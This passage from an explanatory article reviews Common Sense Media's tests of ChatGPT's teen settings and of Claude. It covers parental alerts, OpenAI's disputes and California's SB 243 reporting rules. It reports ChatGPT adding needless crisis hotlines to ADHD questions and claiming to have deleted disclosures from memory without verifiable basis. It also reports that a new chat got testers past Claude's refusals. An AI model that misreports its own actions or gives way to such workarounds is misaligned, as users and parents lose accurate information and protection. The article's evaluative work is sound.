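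ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of the prompts warranted one. A teenager who sees a hotline under every question about concentration may no longer read it when they need it.

The clinicians who read the replies were more positive than these counts suggest. They judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it recognized dangerous physical symptoms and told the teenager to see a doctor. The same replies can therefore support praise or criticism, depending on whether someone quotes the clinicians' judgement or the hotline figures.

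Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, so the teen settings may not explain the differences. Running the prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because a similar fall there would suggest that a change in the model was responsible. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

Outside testers may not know which version of a chatbot they are testing. In the middle of one conversation about symptoms of psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester for feedback on "a new version of ChatGPT". The account was evidently part of an experiment, so the replies it received may have differed from what most teenagers were getting.

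The institute criticized Claude in a March 2026 report for asking too many follow-up questions in conversations about mental health, and ChatGPT in an October report for asking almost none. Nearly every ChatGPT crisis reply contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. The two criticisms are compatible because the questions serve different purposes. "Are you safe right now?" helps to judge the danger, while "Do you want to tell me more?" can keep someone talking when they should be calling a doctor. Simply training a model to ask more or fewer questions would therefore address neither criticism.

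### What a new chat resets

Common Sense Media's *Claude* (2026) reports on tests of the website and app in January and February, in which testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude did well within a single conversation. When a tester showed signs of crisis, it offered a helpline, kept to its position when the tester pushed back, and took the earlier distress into account when a later question looked innocent.

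When testers mentioned suicidal thoughts and Claude then refused to give them information about harmful substances, they could often get it by opening a new conversation, even with memory switched on. The longer conversation was safer here, as it was for most of the models in Yang and colleagues' staged dialogues.

Common Sense Media rated Claude a moderate risk and says the failures recurred across testers and conditions, but it gives no failure rates. Its results also can't be compared with ChatGPT's percentages to decide which product is safer, because the prompts and scoring differed.

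ChatGPT also detected signs that a user was underage without changing the account to match. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. Claude, whose terms exclude anyone under 18, also kept responding to testers after strong evidence that they were minors.

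ChatGPT's break reminders apparently depend on the length of a single chat. Testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none when they split three-hour sessions across several chats, although parents would presumably care about the total time.

The homework tutor was the easiest chatbot to get round. OpenAI's Study mode gives hints instead of answers, and parents can schedule it. But the teen version often offers a button that shows the answer, and a pupil can leave the scheduled mode by making one small edit to a message. With Study mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested turning it on, but it completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch.

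In another conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said it had been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory. The tester couldn't tell whether that was true, or whether one of OpenAI's safety summaries still mentioned the conversation.

### The dispute over alerts

Parents who link their account to a teenager's are supposed to get an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger. OpenAI told Engadget that its employees review everything the system flags before an alert goes out, and that they aim to send it within an hour.

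The institute's dozen or more linked accounts that produced no alerts were all new, and the conversations on them lasted between a few minutes and an hour. The wider testing ran for weeks and produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour but didn't include the time of the conversation that triggered them.

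OpenAI disputes the test. It told the institute that alerts can't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. It told Marketplace that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, in which case it wouldn't show whether alerts work as designed. The institute says some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. According to Yeni Şafak, it had also confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched.

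The result depends on the accounts that had been linked for longer, and the institute doesn't say how many there were. The result is weak if there were two, but if there were ten, OpenAI's objection explains very little. The delay also affects real families. OpenAI mentioned it on the help page only after the test, so a parent who linked the accounts one evening because something seemed wrong could not have known that the alerts weren't on yet.

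Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on weeks of accumulated history than on how serious a message is. That may be right, but the accounts differed in other ways. The accounts that produced no alerts were new, on the free plan and in some cases only just linked, while those that produced alerts were on paid plans and had been in use for weeks. A better test would be to make a single explicit disclosure on an account that had been linked for a month and used only for homework.

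Engadget notes that the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute. This makes it less likely that the institute set out to damage OpenAI. The institute campaigns for children's safety, so it still has reasons to publicize failures, and OpenAI has reasons to play them down. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave it no say over the findings.

### What the law makes companies report

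Common Sense Media credits OpenAI with publishing more about this launch than many companies do, but says the company has released no safety data on individual features that outsiders could use to check its claims. The figures companies do publish are often hard to use. On the day the report came out, OpenAI said fewer than 2% of teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT, but without the total number of teenage users, nobody can work out how many people that is.

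Companion-chatbot laws could force operators to disclose more. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to have and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year, and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

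A count of referrals can't show how many people should have had one. If W conversations call for a referral and U do not, the reported number is

R = h × W + f × U

where h is the share of the first group that gets a referral and f is the share of the second group that gets one needlessly. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 conversations a year that call for a referral, and each reports 80,000 referrals. The first may have reached 80,000 of the people who needed help. The second may have reached 40,000 of them and sent another 40,000 referrals to people with questions about ADHD. The second company could even improve its number by adding a hotline to more replies at random.

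Estimating h and f would require independent clinicians to rate a random sample of real conversations, including ones in which the chatbot made no referral. SB 243 doesn't require that, and its count covers only crisis referrals, so the novelist would never appear in it and Allan Brooks might not have either.
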